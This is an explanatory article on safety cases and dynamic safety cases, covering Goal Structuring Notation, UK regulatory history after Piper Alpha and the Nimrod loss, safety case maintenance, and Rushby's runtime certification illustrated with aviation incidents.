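# Dynamic safety cases: from systems engineering to frontier AI

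## What a safety case is and how it came to be required

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system may be an oil platform, a nuclear reactor, an aircraft or a piece of software. In several industries, especially in the United Kingdom, the organisation responsible for a hazardous system must produce a safety case and submit it to a regulator. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as safety, security or dependability.

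Most safety cases describe a system as it was when someone approved it. A dynamic safety case has elements linked to data from operation and is revised according to stated rules. The term dates from 2015, and researchers have since applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two kinds of safety case have the same parts.

### Claims, evidence and argument

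The usual British definition of a safety case comes from a defence standard. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, repeats this definition. It requires an argument and its evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is what people have observed, measured, tested or calculated. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to believe the claim.

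In one of the manual's examples, the claim is that aircrew are competent for their tasks. The argument is that they have qualified, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are periodically reassessed by examiners. The evidence is course reports, logbooks and records of check flights. Readers need the argument to know what these records are meant to show, but it is only an assertion without them. Writing the argument down can also help correct the claim. "All aircrew are qualified" is false of any unit that trains people, since students fly too, so the manual replaces it with the claim that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from qualified instructors.

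Large cases repeat this pattern in layers. A top claim rests on smaller claims, which are broken down further until evidence can support each one directly. The full case for a complex system can be vast, so its owners also write a safety case report, which summarizes the argument at one point in time and refers to the evidence.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the California research institute SRI International, wrote much of the early work on certifying software. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he calls the arguments in safety cases inductive, meaning that the premises give strong grounds for the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size, or know everything about the environment in which it will run. There is also no generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, so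 the verdict on a safety case is largely a matter of judgement.

### Standards that leave the argument unstated

Much certification works without a safety case. In standards-based certification, a committee of experts agrees on the processes a developer should follow and the evidence it should produce, and the certifier checks that the developer has done so. In goal-based certification, the regulator sets the goal, and the developer chooses the methods and evidence and must argue that they suffice. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) holds that both approaches rest on claims, evidence and argument. A standard, however, specifies the evidence and leaves the claims and argument largely implicit.

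Airliner software is the classic example. For two decades the governing guidelines were DO-178B, which sorted software into five levels by how bad a failure would be. Developers had to meet 66 objectives at Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D.

One Level A objective is a form of test coverage called Modified Condition/Decision Coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a line of code permits reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and the wheels are turning. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. Engineers derive the tests from the written requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

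Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, finds three plausible purposes for this objective, and the guidelines don't state which is meant. The obvious one is to test the code thoroughly. The second is to make developers write very detailed requirements, because tests based on the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code itself. The third is to expose stray code that might one day run unexpectedly, because code that no requirement-based test can reach shows up as a gap in the coverage. Some certification experts have told Rushby that the better requirements are the real benefit.

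The ambiguity matters when a developer wants to use an alternative method, which DO-178B allows if the applicant can show that it meets the intent of the objective. The developer might offer a new technique that checks the code as thoroughly as MC/DC testing does, and a certifier might accept it without anyone noticing that the other two benefits had been lost. The 2011 revision, DO-178C, names an assurance case as one way to present the reasons for an alternative method.

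A second gap concerns failure rates. US regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that no aircraft of the type ever meets it, and their guidance puts this at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby reconstructs the figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 conditions, and each may occur about once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours. Testing cannot confirm such a low rate for software; Rushby estimates that rates can be measured accurately only down to about 10⁻³. The objectives in DO-178B concern whether the code is correct, and more of them apply to more critical software. There may be a good reason why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, but the guidelines don't give one. Analysts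 who ran automated checks on Level A and Level B avionics software found no discernible difference in their anomaly rates. Rushby suggests one innocent explanation, that suppliers may use the same development process for both levels and only add tests for Level A.

Still, the standards-based approach has a strong record in aviation. As of 2011, Rushby could find no crash in passenger service that investigators had attributed to software error. But aviation suits the approach unusually well, because airliners resemble one another, new generations arrive ten or twenty years apart, and investigators study every accident. Where systems differ widely or change fast, a fixed standard may require too much in some places and too little in others.

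Safety cases, however, get less scrutiny than standards. Many people with different interests argue over a standard before it is published, while perhaps only the developers and one regulator ever read a given safety case closely. People also tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and a team writing a case for its own product will find that hard to avoid. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Rushby prefers a hybrid, in which the community writes its standards as template arguments and each developer adapts a template to the system at hand. That would keep the wide scrutiny and still make the reasoning explicit.

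### Drawing the argument

Early safety cases were long prose documents, and their reasoning was hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, engineers at the University of York, reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument, which was often convincing once found.

The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that shows claims, the strategies that break them down, the evidence and the assumptions. It began in an early 1990s project with industrial partners including Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study for the UK's national assessment of university research, the industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The main rival notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the company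 Adelard, mostly uses different shapes and arrows and gives more room to the written justification of each step.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. Context sets the scope of a claim or explains its terms, a justification gives the reason for a choice, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Two kinds of arrow join these elements. SupportedBy runs from a claim to whatever backs it up, and InContextOf attaches context, assumptions and justifications.

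An electric kettle with a metal body is enough to show how this works. The argument below is an invented illustration.

| Element | Shape | Text | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen. | Top claim |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over each hazard on the hazard list | Supports G1 |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The kettle switches itself off before it boils dry. | Supports G1 through S1 |
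| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The metal body cannot give the user a dangerous shock. | Supports G1 through S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Report of the automatic switch-off tests | Supports G2 |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Report of the earth-connection test | Supports G3 |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | The kitchen socket has a working earth connection. | Context of G3 |

The diagram represents the claim that if G2 and G3 are true, G1 is true as well, and a reviewer can challenge that claim directly. For example, no goal covers a child who pulls the cord and spills boiling water, so either the hazard list is incomplete or the kettle's safety argument needs another branch. The same gap could go unnoticed for years in a folder of test reports. GSN makes an argument easier to challenge, but the working group is explicit that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that it is true.

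Assumption A1 differs from the rest of the case because it concerns the house's wiring, which the manufacturer doesn't control. If a live wire comes loose inside the kettle and touches the metal, the earth wire carries the current away and a fuse or breaker cuts the power. The earth-connection test shows only that the kettle's part of this protection works. If the same kettle is moved to a house with old, unearthed sockets, both test reports are still accurate, but G3 is now false and G1 no longer holds, even though the kettle hasn't changed.

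### From nuclear plants to Piper Alpha

Safety law was once mostly prescriptive. After an accident, legislators wrote the remedy into the rules. For example, after a broken beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated, the UK required every mine seam to have two ways out. Such rules can only deal with accidents that people already know about.

Nuclear power was the first of the UK's hazardous industries to move towards safety cases. It began using them for reactor design in the 1950s, after the 1957 Windscale accident, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, when the UK was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, the engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They decided to require an explicit argument linking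 the evidence to the safety goals, which was the origin of the structured safety case.

Other industries came to the idea through general safety law. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create risks be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations set goals and leave the methods open. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people the same year, and after a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, a European directive required hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". But offshore oil and gas stayed under an older system of work permits.

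On 6 July 1988 a series of explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. According to a parliamentary debate in Hansard (1990), Cullen believed that the night staff had tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve had been removed, and that gas leaked as a result. The main change, set out in the government's statement on his report (also in Hansard, 1990), was that the operator would keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would review continuously. Because communication and management had failed as much as equipment, the case had to show that the company's own system for managing safety was adequate, as well as the platform's design.

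The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. New regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and operators finished implementing them in November 1995. Rushby reports that within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. That is encouraging, but safety cases were introduced together with a new specialist regulator and new demands on management, so it is unclear how much safety cases contributed.

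The defence, petrochemical, railway, car and medical device industries now use safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them for infusion pumps. A safety case for a chemical plant usually focuses on how people run it, while one for a nuclear reactor usually focuses on the design.

### Who writes a case and who approves it

Whoever creates the risk normally owns the safety case. For an offshore platform, that is the operator, who knows how the installation really works, and the HSE is the regulator. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes the general arrangement, in which the certifying authority or a third party acting for it evaluates the case, and the parties negotiate its exact form. In civil aviation, the manufacturer argues for the safety of the design, the maintenance organisation for that of the upkeep, and the airline for that of the operation.

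The stages are clearest in UK military flying. The Ministry of Defence both creates the risk and regulates it, so it keeps its regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, organisationally separate from the people who fly. The official in charge of buying an aircraft starts the safety case while the aircraft is still a concept, and must show that the aircraft could be operated safely. Before test flying begins, whoever is responsible for those flights needs a case specific to the tests. Before the aircraft enters service, ownership of the main case passes to the senior officer accountable for operating it, who must show that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The case report needs endorsement at each step.

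Endorsement covers only the use and environment the case describes. If commanders want to fly the aircraft in a new role or climate, the owner has to check whether the existing argument still holds and, if it doesn't, extend it with new evidence. An approved case can also become outdated less noticeably, because a system's surroundings can change even when the system does not. Cullen seems to have expected this, and wanted operators to update their cases at regular intervals as well as after any significant change (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

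## The snapshot assumption and early safety case maintenance, 1990s to 2009

A safety argument rests on premises, such as a failure rate, a list of hazards or an earthed socket. When a regulator approves a safety case, it judges that these premises hold and that together they support the top claim. People then rely on the safety case for years. In doing so, they make the snapshot assumption, which is that every premise the claim needs will hold for as long as the system is in use.

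Few engineers would defend the assumption in that form, but organisations tend to rely on a weaker version, which is that any change that breaks a premise will be obvious enough for someone to reopen the case. This holds for a new engine but fails when the metal kettle moves to a house with unearthed sockets, because the manufacturer never hears about the move.

### How an argument goes out of date

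Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, lists seven things that a safety argument depends on and credits the list to Rae (2009). Each can change while a system is in service. Many of the examples below come from *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which the York engineers Kelly and McDermid wrote around 2000.

| What the argument depends on | How it can change in service |
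|---|---|
| The design | Engineers replace a component because nobody makes the original any more. |
| The configuration and environment | The owner runs the system past its planned life, as happened with Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors. |
| The list of hazards | A modification sends fuel through pipes that were previously idle in flight, creating a new fire hazard. |
| The sufficiency of that list | An accident shows that a hazard needs more attention. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft, regulators added a requirement about it. |
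| The risk estimates | A component fails more often than the analysis predicted. |
| The effectiveness of the mitigations | Train drivers hear a warning buzzer so often that they cancel it without thinking. |
| The case for leaving out other mitigations | A safeguard that was once too expensive becomes affordable. |

The last row comes from British safety law, under which whoever creates a risk must reduce it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A safety case can therefore argue that a further safeguard would cost too much for the little safety it adds. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that these decisions need judgement, and that most can be settled by looking at established good practice. But good practice improves, and the 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009), a guide for owners of older industrial systems, warns that what is reasonably practicable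 can change as safety technology and management advance. A safety case can therefore go out of date even if the system, its users and its surroundings all stay the same.

A safety case may need updating even when only people's knowledge of the system has changed. If a component fails more often than predicted, the prediction may already have been wrong when the case was approved. Kelly and McDermid note that the first version of a safety case is usually written before the system has operated, so it depends on estimates of how the machine and its operators will behave. They consider it almost inevitable that the owner will have to update the case, even if the design and the regulations never change.

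### What the early standards asked for

Official rules did not endorse the snapshot assumption. Britain's 1994 railway regulations required anyone who had prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". The nuclear safety principles of 1992 stated that any in-service tests and inspections claimed in a safety case should be included in the maintenance schedule. Under Defence Standard 00-55, which covered military software, changes to a system's deployment should be checked against the assumptions in its safety case. It also required contractors to run a closed-loop system for reporting, analysing and correcting incidents that might affect safety. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Development*, likewise used a working definition in which a safety case argues that a system will be acceptably safe "throughout its life".

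These documents gave little advice on how to maintain a safety case. From the published literature and conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, Kelly and McDermid identified four difficulties. A change, such as a small adjustment to how operators work, may look too minor to matter. Even when someone recognises its importance, its indirect effects are hard to find in a long prose document. The team then has to decide how much of the case to rewrite, from none of it to all of it, and often does not record why. If the original authors never wrote down their assumptions, their successors have to work out what these were before they can tell whether a change affects them.

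### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid's solution was to use a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to map how the parts of a safety case depend on each other. The first three steps of their five-step process identify the damage a change has done to the safety case, and the last two repair it.

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case. The challenge may be a new regulation, evidence from operation, or a change in the system or its use.
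2. Find the element of the diagram that the challenge affects, and put a cross over it.
3. Follow the arrows from that element to find everything else that might be affected.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, working down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

The third step has explicit rules. A change to a goal, strategy or solution calls into question its links to the claims above it, to whatever supports it from below, and to its stated context. A change to a piece of context spreads further, because every claim underneath inherits that context. The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify everything the change could affect, and an engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong decision could hide the consequences of the change.

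Their worked example is a computer-based control system that must shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. The main claim is that the system always responds in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code supports this with a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in separate timing tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the software tool that performed the analysis.

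The engineer puts a cross over the analysis results. This casts doubt on the claim that the analysis found the slowest path through the code, then on the 2.7-second figure, and potentially on the 5-second claim. The test result still supports the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare, but the argument is weaker because tests can miss the slowest path.

The owner could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair until it can be combined with later changes, or build a new argument. Kelly and McDermid prefer to rerun the analysis on a corrected version of the tool, because nothing else was at fault. Before doing so, the engineer checks whether the repair would affect anything else and finds an assumption that the timings for individual computer instructions are correct. The new analysis must preserve this assumption. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineer works down the argument,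 leaving the 5-second claim unchanged, changing 2.7 seconds to 2.9, and replacing the reference to the old results.

In the kettle example, an unearthed socket is a change of context. It breaks assumption A1, which undermines the claim about electric shocks and therefore the top claim, but it doesn't affect the claim about switching off. The manufacturer could restrict the top claim to kitchens with earthed sockets or give the kettle a plastic body. A plastic body would create a new challenge, because the switch-off tests used the metal version. Kelly and McDermid's process treats each repair as another change to trace, so a single problem may take several rounds of repair.

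They also suggest two ways to build arguments that tolerate change, both of which the reactor argument uses. One is to leave a margin between what a claim requires and what the evidence shows, which they compare to a car's crumple zone. The other is to support a claim with independent kinds of evidence, so that one flaw can't undermine them all.

The method can only trace dependencies that appear in the diagram, and some don't. For example, a study of how components fail may supply the numbers for a separate calculation of how often a hazard will occur, with no arrow between the two. The diagram also has to match the documents it summarizes. Kelly and McDermid found software support essential for all but trivial examples, and they built the process into a tool called the Safety Argument Manager. They don't report measuring whether teams using it miss fewer changes than teams without it.

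A more basic difficulty is that steps two to five can begin only after somebody notices a problem. If train drivers gradually stop paying attention to a buzzer, the diagram will look the same. Researchers later tried to use software to monitor such assumptions.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot air duct.

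The danger had built up over decades. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and a modification in about 1979 extended the hot-air system. *Urgent Operational Requirements* (Cant and Mahony, 2011) describes how the Falklands War of 1982 created an urgent need for the Nimrod to stay airborne for up to 20 hours. Engineers modified the aircraft to refuel in flight, and revised the design in 1989. Pipes that had not been used in flight now carried fuel close to the hot duct. These changes to the aircraft's design and use also changed its hazards.

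But the Nimrod is an imperfect example of the snapshot assumption. Regulations did not require safety cases for military aircraft until September 2002. The Nimrod's was written between 2001 and 2005, long after the dangerous modifications, so it could have covered the modified aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

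The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately withheld the scale of these gaps from its customer, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod. The team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. The whole exercise cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

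Many of those involved drew the wrong conclusion from the Nimrod's operational experience. They assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, despite fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, an incident that Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call". A rule for feeding incidents back into the safety argument might have helped, but only if people also read the argument.

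Haddon-Cave's wider complaint was that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the problems again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote enormous documents about it. These documents tended to describe old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring wear and age. Once finished, they sat on shelves and did not help anyone keep track of hazards. At the Nimrod's home base, few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that it had a safety case.

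Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar complaints, describing railway safety cases written mainly to satisfy regulations. One said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers, and one "through-life" case for each type of aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove the system was safe.

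### Reasons to approve a case once

*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), summarizes the traditional view that a safety case should give enough confidence to put a system into service and shouldn't need frequent updates afterwards. On this view, if operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. This sets a useful standard for the original work, because developers who expect to fix the argument later may accept weaker evidence at the start. It is less convincing as a rule for the whole life of a system, because an argument can be sound for the original use and still fail when the use changes.

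A fixed version also gives reviewers something definite to approve. Test results apply to a particular configuration, and a regulator can compare them with a particular set of claims. If the argument changes every week, it may be hard to tell which version reviewers have accepted. Accountability also depends on a fixed version, because the person who signs a safety case needs to know what it contained when they signed it.

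Frequent revision can also make bad news easier to explain away. When operational data contradict a claim, Kelly and McDermid suggest weakening the requirement as one possible repair. That may be legitimate, but an owner under commercial pressure could use it to avoid an expensive redesign. Kelly later called the result an "apologetic safety case", one that admits something doesn't quite work as intended and then argues that this is acceptable.

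Updating a safety case is also costly. Every revision takes engineers' time, and a major one may require new tests and another independent review. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) acknowledge that critics object to the substantial cost of safety cases, and that the effectiveness of most safety activities is very hard to measure. It is therefore difficult to say how much each update improves safety.

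One-off approval is easiest to defend where little changes. The Military Aviation Authority notes that commercial aviation can divide the safety argument among several organisations because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft fly varied and sometimes hostile missions, so the authority wants a single safety case covering the aircraft, its people and its environment.

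### Through-life safety cases in UK defence

The Nimrod Review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA began work as an independent regulator on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel, which followed up the Review's recommendations. Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation, says the Review still influences its approach to safety.

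The Ministry of Defence's current policy, *Safety Cases* (2023), requires the teams that deliver equipment to "establish and maintain through-life safety cases". For large, complex systems, they must also use a standard tool to check the coverage of the safety case report. Under the ministry's more detailed *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), reports on a system in operation should include how often safety-related events occur and any action needed to keep the system safe.

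For older equipment without a safety case, the team instead carries out a "safety appraisal" of the likely risks in the equipment's present roles, using accident and defect records as well as anecdotal evidence. It does not try to reconstruct the argument the designers might have written. Kelly and McDermid had given the Nimrod inquiry similar advice, to start from the operational risks rather than reverse-engineer a safety case that should have existed decades earlier.

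The Military Aviation Authority calls the argument for a military aircraft in service a "live" safety case and expects its owner to review it regularly. Dated reports record the case's state when the aircraft enters service and periodically after that, so reviewers have a stable document to examine while the case itself can continue to change. Much of the evidence has to come from how people manage safety in practice, such as recurring checks of aircrew, and paperwork alone is not enough.

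The ministry did not adopt all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. He had proposed that the regulator own the safety case for each aircraft, but once an aircraft is in service, the person accountable for operating it owns the case. The ministry also kept the name "safety case" instead of adopting "risk case", and its 2024 guidance still uses the definition he wanted to replace.

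## Moving certification to run time, 2007 to 2014

Even a "live" military safety case depends on people to notice changes and repair the argument. That may be fast enough for an aircraft that keeps the same configuration for years, but it is too slow for software that chooses its configuration at startup or changes it during operation. In two papers from 2007 and 2008, John Rushby suggested that machines could do some of this work. He proposed runtime certification, in which part of the checking that supports certification is done while the system runs.

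### Checking one configuration instead of all of them

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies whole airplanes, engines and propellers rather than separate pieces of software, because safety depends on how all the parts interact. But the finished whole is becoming harder to examine in advance. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008), a set of conference slides, describes practices that delay the point at which flight software takes its final form. Some developers assemble it from ready-made components. Some systems configure themselves when they load. At the extreme, adaptive software changes its behaviour in flight, for example to keep control of a damaged aircraft.

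In a modern airliner, many programs share computers. Configuration data determine which programs load, how much memory and processor time each one gets, and which can communicate. These data can run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in them could disable many functions at once. Testing is difficult because there are many possible configurations, and a particular system may configure itself only once, at installation.

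Before deployment, certifiers have to consider every configuration that the software might choose. Twenty independent on/off options, for instance, give 1,048,576 configurations. At installation, only one configuration is about to be used, so a program that can compare it with the system's requirements can do the certifier's check without considering the others. Rushby called this "just-in-time certification".

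Only automated calculations can move to run time in this way. People still have to examine the checking program and the requirements beforehand, since an error in either would affect every installation. Checking at run time also means finding problems later. If the aircraft is still at the gate, it can wait while engineers correct a bad configuration, but in flight it needs a safe fallback. For software that plans its own actions, Rushby mentions starting from a safe default and using the available time to look for improvements.

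The same approach could apply to components that meet for the first time during operation. Each would publish a model of how it behaves and what it needs from others, and software would check whether the models fit together. A component with a fault would publish a weaker model.

A faulty component might also publish a false model. For sensors, Rushby addresses this by combining several of them. Each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value. Suppose three airspeed sensors report 248–252, 250–256 and 300–304 knots, and at most one is faulty. The true speed must lie in at least two of the ranges, so it is between 250 and 252 knots. In general, tolerating f faulty sensors takes 2f + 1 sensors.

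### Counting partial failures

Components often fail only partly. If an airliner loses one source of airspeed data, its autopilot may keep working with reduced abilities. If each component has m kinds of degraded behaviour, n components have mⁿ combinations, because each behaviour of one component can occur with any behaviour of the others. With three degraded behaviours each, five components have 243 combinations and ten have 59,049. Failures can also cascade, as one component's reduced service forces a second to degrade, which then degrades the first further.

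Rushby's solution is to rank the behaviours. Level 0 is normal service, and higher numbers mean worse service. Engineers assign internal faults to the same levels. They then prove that each component provides level i or better whenever its own faults are at level i and every component it deals with provides level i or better.

This rule limits both problems. Engineers no longer examine each combination, because the proof for a component covers everything its neighbours might do at a given level. Ten components with three degraded levels each need thirty proofs, plus ten for normal service. The rule also stops the cascade. If the air data system drops to level 2, a healthy autopilot must still provide level 2 or better, so it cannot push the air data system down to level 3. However, engineers have to rank very different failures on a single scale, and they cannot derive the ranking by calculation.

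Proofs about separate components can also miss how components affect each other through the machinery they control, because computer scientists usually reason about the data that components exchange. For example, a jet engine must stay at idle while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, or the thrust could blow them off. The data passing between the two controllers would not reveal this, so the models have to describe the engine and the reverser as well as the software.

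### Assumptions written as part of a proof

In his 2008 paper, Rushby used the safety argument itself to decide what software should monitor. He writes each step of the argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

In words, if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, then system S provably meets requirement R. The symbol ⊢ means "proves".

In the kettle example, A₁ is that the socket has a working earth connection, S is the kettle's design, and R is that the metal body can't give the user a dangerous shock. If the socket is unearthed, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that kettle. A circuit that tested the earth connection before each use would monitor A₁ at run time.

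Some advocates of safety cases prefer a looser form of argument, developed by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a conclusion may hold "presumably" or "probably". Rushby objects that the doubts in a safety case are mostly about facts nobody knows yet. Stating these facts as assumptions makes clear what would have to be true and lets software check the reasoning.

Rushby's slides for the paper list four grounds for accepting an assumption: a separate argument supports it, all the system tests succeeded, no failed test implicated it, or a monitor checks it at run time. Only the monitor can detect a change after the system enters service. That matters because Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main cause of failure in certified software.

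A violated assumption may call for anything from a log entry to a repair, because some violations are harmless until something else fails. An unearthed kettle, for example, is harmless until a wire comes loose inside it.

### The Boeing 777 near Perth

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing through about 38,000 feet after leaving Perth, Australia, when its nose pitched up. The aircraft rose to about 41,000 feet while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The displays showed it approaching its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, flew back to Perth manually and landed safely.

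The fault was in a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. According to Rushby, the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its designers had assumed that at most one would be faulty. He concludes that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because a system can't always detect which of its components have failed.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), gives a more complicated explanation. One accelerometer had failed in June 2001, producing high readings, and the unit had stopped using it. An onboard computer recorded the fault, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. About a second before the upset in 2005, another accelerometer failed. The software excluded it but, because of a hidden error, began using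 the first one again. The certification tests had never included this sequence of events.

These details make Rushby's example less convincing. The unit had detected the first fault four years earlier, so a monitor would only have needed to check that the flight controls never used a sensor recorded as failed. One run-time check did reduce the initial pitching. The flight computer compared the unit's acceleration figures with those from an independent backup. Analysis and tests during development had indicated that this comparison was unnecessary, but Boeing kept it.

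### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Some assumptions are hard to measure, and engineers never write others down. For these cases, Rushby suggests monitoring for anomalies, or departures from the software's usual behaviour. The method comes from computer security, where a change in a program's behaviour may be a sign of a virus.

Rushby would work out a program's normal behaviour by recording how it behaves during its tests. The record could include the order in which the program passes certain points in its code, and relationships between its variables that never change. Critical software is tested so thoroughly that this should give an accurate picture of its correct behaviour. Security tools often work out normal behaviour by analysing the code instead, but this would not help with a mistaken assumption, because the mistake is already in the code and would count as normal.

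An alarm may still mean only that the software has met a harmless situation that nobody tested. Rushby therefore suggests that it may be best to log the anomaly, which would at least show engineers where the tests were incomplete. The sequence of failures near Perth was untested, so such a monitor might have raised an alarm, though probably too late to prevent the upset.

### Safety properties and the A340's fuel

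Rushby would take the properties to monitor from the safety argument for the whole system, because monitoring should give the clearest warning when it checks safety directly. Checking whether each piece of software meets its own requirements is less useful, since certified software nearly always meets them, even when the system around it is unsafe.

These have to be safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that they state that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never falls below its minimum level". If the level does fall too low, the monitor can detect the violation at that point. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the pumps will eventually move fuel". No monitor can detect a violation of this, because however long it has waited, the pumps might still start later.

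Adding a deadline solves the problem. "The pumps activate at least once an hour" is a safety property, because an hour without activity is something bad that a monitor can observe. An hour would be too long, however, if the tank could run dry in forty minutes.

The example comes from an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) led the inquiry and published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007). About 11 hours after takeoff, one engine lost power, and a few minutes later another began to fail. The tanks feeding these engines were empty because fuel had stopped moving into them from other tanks. The crew opened valves by hand, which restored the second engine, and landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

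Two computers managed the fuel. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier was in control. Rushby explains that this computer calculated the right commands, but its fault prevented it from sending them. Backup systems did not take over, because the computers had not both reported failure. A monitor could have revealed the problem by checking a deadline for pumping fuel or a minimum level in the tanks feeding the engines. Monitoring the computer against its detailed requirements would not have revealed it, because those requirements were faulty.

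The aircraft had a separate low-fuel warning, but the AAIB found that the warning computer disregarded it because its logic had determined that at least one fuel computer was still working. Although the aircraft monitored the right property, the warning could reach the crew only if another computer correctly detected that the fuel computers had failed.

### When the response makes matters worse

On 12 May 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went out of control near West Palm Beach, Florida. It rolled steeply left and right and dropped more than 3,000 feet, seriously injuring one passenger. During the upset, the main flight displays disappeared for two to three seconds.

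The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced this to an automatic safeguard. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the display computers monitored how quickly their readings changed. If the roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, the computers reset themselves and checked for unreliable data. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the pilots lost their main displays and had only standby instruments "when the situation was at its gravest", as the first officer put it.

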